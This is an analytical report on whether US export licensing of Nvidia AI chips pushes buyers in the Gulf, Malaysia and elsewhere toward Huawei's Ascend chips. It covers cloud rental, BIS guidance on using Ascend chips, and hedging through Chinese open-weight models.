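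South Korean interest in Huawei's chips would be weaker evidence about American conditions than interest from the Gulf, because South Korean companies don't face the licence requirement that applies there. They would mostly be choosing on price and waiting times. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) links Huawei's planned launch in the country to rising demand for AI computing. Brazil is a better test because it has needed licences since November. But in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said in a June interview that the new chips were still at an early stage of deployment even in China.

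The Gulf has bought plenty of other Chinese technology. Lee cites a count of dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE with Chinese technology companies since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime. By comparison, the 35,000 US chips G42 is allowed to buy would cost about $1.4 billion at $40,000 each.

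### Renting from Huawei

Huawei now serves foreign customers without exporting chips. In mid-November 2026, Huawei and several other Chinese companies opened a data centre on China's southern coast for customers abroad. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts the cost at 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers generally, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

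At Epoch AI's assumed price, the data centre's entire budget would buy 7,500 chips. The real number must be lower, because the budget also had to cover other costs. That is enough chips to serve many small customers, but very few compared with the Gulf's plans.

IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) describes remarkable demand for Huawei's AI cluster rental service, partly for geopolitical reasons and partly because customers want more than one supplier. Customer numbers or signed contracts would be much better evidence of demand.

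Renting requires no American licence, American inspector or large upfront payment, and the buyer can stop when the contract ends. But it is a poor fit for a project like Malaysia's, because running the service on chips in China would send the data abroad. Renting from Huawei also makes the buyer dependent on Beijing instead of Washington, and Beijing restricts exports too. TechNode listed new Chinese controls on certain robots the day after Huawei's launch.

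### The legal risk of using Ascend chips

The United States has tried to make Huawei's chips risky to own. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on General Prohibition 10, a rule that bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing a controlled item if they know someone has broken US export rules in connection with it.

According to the guidance, advanced Chinese chips probably depend on American software or machinery, so American rules cover them even when a factory in China makes them. Making or supplying them would therefore have needed a licence, which the maker or supplier probably didn't have. Anyone who now uses the chips may be dealing in illegally made or shipped goods, and after BIS's warning they would struggle to say they didn't know.

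BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules, then softened this to a warning about the risk. It named three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Malaysia was considering one of them. This is especially awkward because, as Epoch AI notes, a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, both of which Huawei obtained despite US restrictions.

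The 950 series came out after the guidance, so BIS didn't name it. Under Crowell & Moring's broad reading, the guidance would still cover it, and the 950's TPP of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled class of chips. It is less clear whether the prohibition applies to renting. It covers "use", but a Brazilian company that rents time on a chip in China never possesses the chip, and BIS long treated remote computing as outside its export rules.

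How much the guidance deters a buyer depends on its other business with America. A data centre with no American customers, suppliers or bank loans has little to lose. Humain would risk its Nvidia licences if it bought from Huawei, which it has promised never to do. In November, BIS began requiring licences for most buyers in Malaysia. That gave the Malaysian government a reason to want a second supplier, but it also lets BIS ask about Huawei equipment every time a Malaysian company applies for Nvidia chips.

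A country hedges best by holding American and Chinese chips at the same time, but the BIS guidance makes that risky. A buyer that wants Chinese chips as a backup may have to put them in a separate company or a government building, away from any operator that needs American licences. Even then, BIS could decide that the operator is connected to whoever holds the Chinese chips.

### Routes that avoid Huawei

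Buyers have other alternatives to Nvidia, but most of them protect against commercial problems and leave American control in place.

| Route | US permission | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from AMD, Qualcomm or Cerebras | Same licence rules as Nvidia | Nvidia's prices, queues and decisions |
| Renting from an American cloud company | The customer normally needs none | Licence delays and the cost of buying chips |
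| Owning data centres abroad | Depends on the host country | Licence rules and physical danger at home |
| Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia chips | Same licence rules for the chips | Losing access to American AI models |

**American rivals to Nvidia.** Humain's AMD chips and G42's purchases from Cerebras are still subject to the licence rules, which apply to powerful chips whoever makes them. Buying from another American supplier does help when a problem starts at Nvidia. When Nvidia stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, a company with an AMD order might have avoided the halt, although it would still have needed a licence.

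An Indonesian bank can rent Nvidia chips from Amazon or Microsoft without applying to BIS, and those companies can bring new chips into Indonesia if their suppliers report the sales. The bank avoids licensing and inspections because it never holds the hardware, but Washington can still regulate the cloud company directly, and the company can close the bank's account. Renting is probably the easiest option for a firm that just wants computing, but it offers much less to a government that wants its own AI industry.

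**Data centres abroad.** The Emirati investor MGX has put money into Paris, which Just Security reads as an attempt to keep technological options open. Most buyers in France haven't needed a licence for Nvidia chips. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has also invested heavily in foreign data infrastructure. Investing abroad avoids the licence rules in the Gulf for now, but the chips are still American, BIS can change the rules for France as well, and the jobs and servers are abroad. The November 2026 control on large-scale services to Chinese companies would also apply in Paris.

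Saudi Aramco has also invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. Quantum computers can't do the work of AI chips, so the investment doesn't give Aramco a substitute if Nvidia's chips stop arriving. India plans to have its own processor by 2029, which would be more relevant to that problem.

### Chinese models on American chips

Using Chinese AI models is the easiest way to hedge, and Gulf companies such as Aramco, which uses DeepSeek, already do it. Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily take it back, whereas an American developer that sells access over the internet can cut a customer off within hours.

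The company still needs Nvidia servers, and the licence that comes with them, to run the model. A free model therefore doesn't weaken BIS's control over the hardware in the short run.

Using DeepSeek may make a company less dependent on US chips later. A company that builds its services around an American model sold over the internet would have to rebuild them to stop using it. One that builds on DeepSeek can run the same model on either Nvidia or Huawei chips, and DeepInfer should make switching easier. Adopting the model is therefore a first step towards a second chip supplier, even if the company chose it only because it was free. Until the company buys Chinese chips, outsiders can't tell whether price or access to a second supplier matters more to it.

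### Whether strict terms hand markets to Huawei

Nvidia has argued for years that export controls help its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls on China a failure, and David Sacks treated Malaysia's short-lived Huawei project as a sign that more would follow. On this view, a buyer that finds American terms too slow or intrusive would go to Huawei. Huawei would spend the revenue on better chips, developers would learn its software, and the United States would lose the sale and any say over how the country uses AI.

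Part of this argument is sound, although Nvidia would make it whether or not it was true, because it wants to sell more chips. Epoch AI, which is sceptical about Huawei's chances, describes how Nvidia improved its software by working with demanding customers who exposed its faults. Chinese AI companies could now do the same for Huawei. Foreign customers would help too, so even small exports could matter more than their market share suggests.

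Huawei's sales in China seem to support Nvidia, but they are a poor guide to what buyers in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur would choose. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, but the claim is plausible, because Washington doesn't let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips directly to Chinese customers. Humain can buy those chips if it accepts the conditions. Even in China, the leading AI companies still prefer Nvidia for training when they can get it.

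Sceptics doubt that China can export many chips, because Huawei can't meet demand at home and has raised its prices, and its best chip is about half as fast as an H100. If they are right, Chinese exports should stay small until China makes much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), however strict the American terms are. If Nvidia is right, orders for Huawei's Ascend chips should start to appear in the countries where the terms have become stricter, beginning with the five that came under licensing in November 2026.

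Sales so far support the sceptics. By late August 2026, Huawei had tried for more than a year to export Ascend chips without completing a deal, according to Stan. The Gulf accepted American conditions throughout that time, and Egypt announced an Nvidia project after receiving a firm offer from Huawei. But for most of that period Huawei was offering tiny numbers of older chips, so its failure to sell them is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to thousands of 950DTs with working software on a 12-month schedule.

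Sceptics usually measure Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, which can also mislead, because a country only needs enough chips for its own plans. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Epoch AI points out that this is only 12% to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it is more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026.

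G42's first allowance of 35,000 GB300s has about as much computing power as 120,000 H100s. Matching it would take nearly 14% of Huawei's output in 2026, but perhaps 1% or less in 2030. By then G42 will want far more chips, and better ones, so Huawei still might not meet its needs. A country with smaller ambitions could have a usable alternative years earlier than G42.

Governments that want a few thousand chips for public services would therefore gain bargaining power first. They could tell Washington that they will accept a licence but not inspections or customer lists, and buy elsewhere if it refuses. Buyers that want to train leading models could not make that threat credibly until later. American officials would have less reason to lose a sale over conditions that buyers find intrusive but that do little to stop diversion, such as matching investment, so those conditions would be most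 at risk.

Washington could respond without relaxing its security conditions. In Egypt it put together a competing offer, and elsewhere it could compete on financing, delivery times or easier licences for trusted companies. It could also enforce the Ascend guidance against a few early buyers to deter others, though that might convince some countries that depending on American chips is dangerous.

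Malaysia's national AI project is the nearest test of whether US rules push buyers towards Chinese chips. The government was already considering Huawei chips in September, two months before the United States required licences for most Malaysian buyers. If it now buys them, that timing means the licence rule can't be the whole explanation, though Nvidia's supporters will probably blame it.
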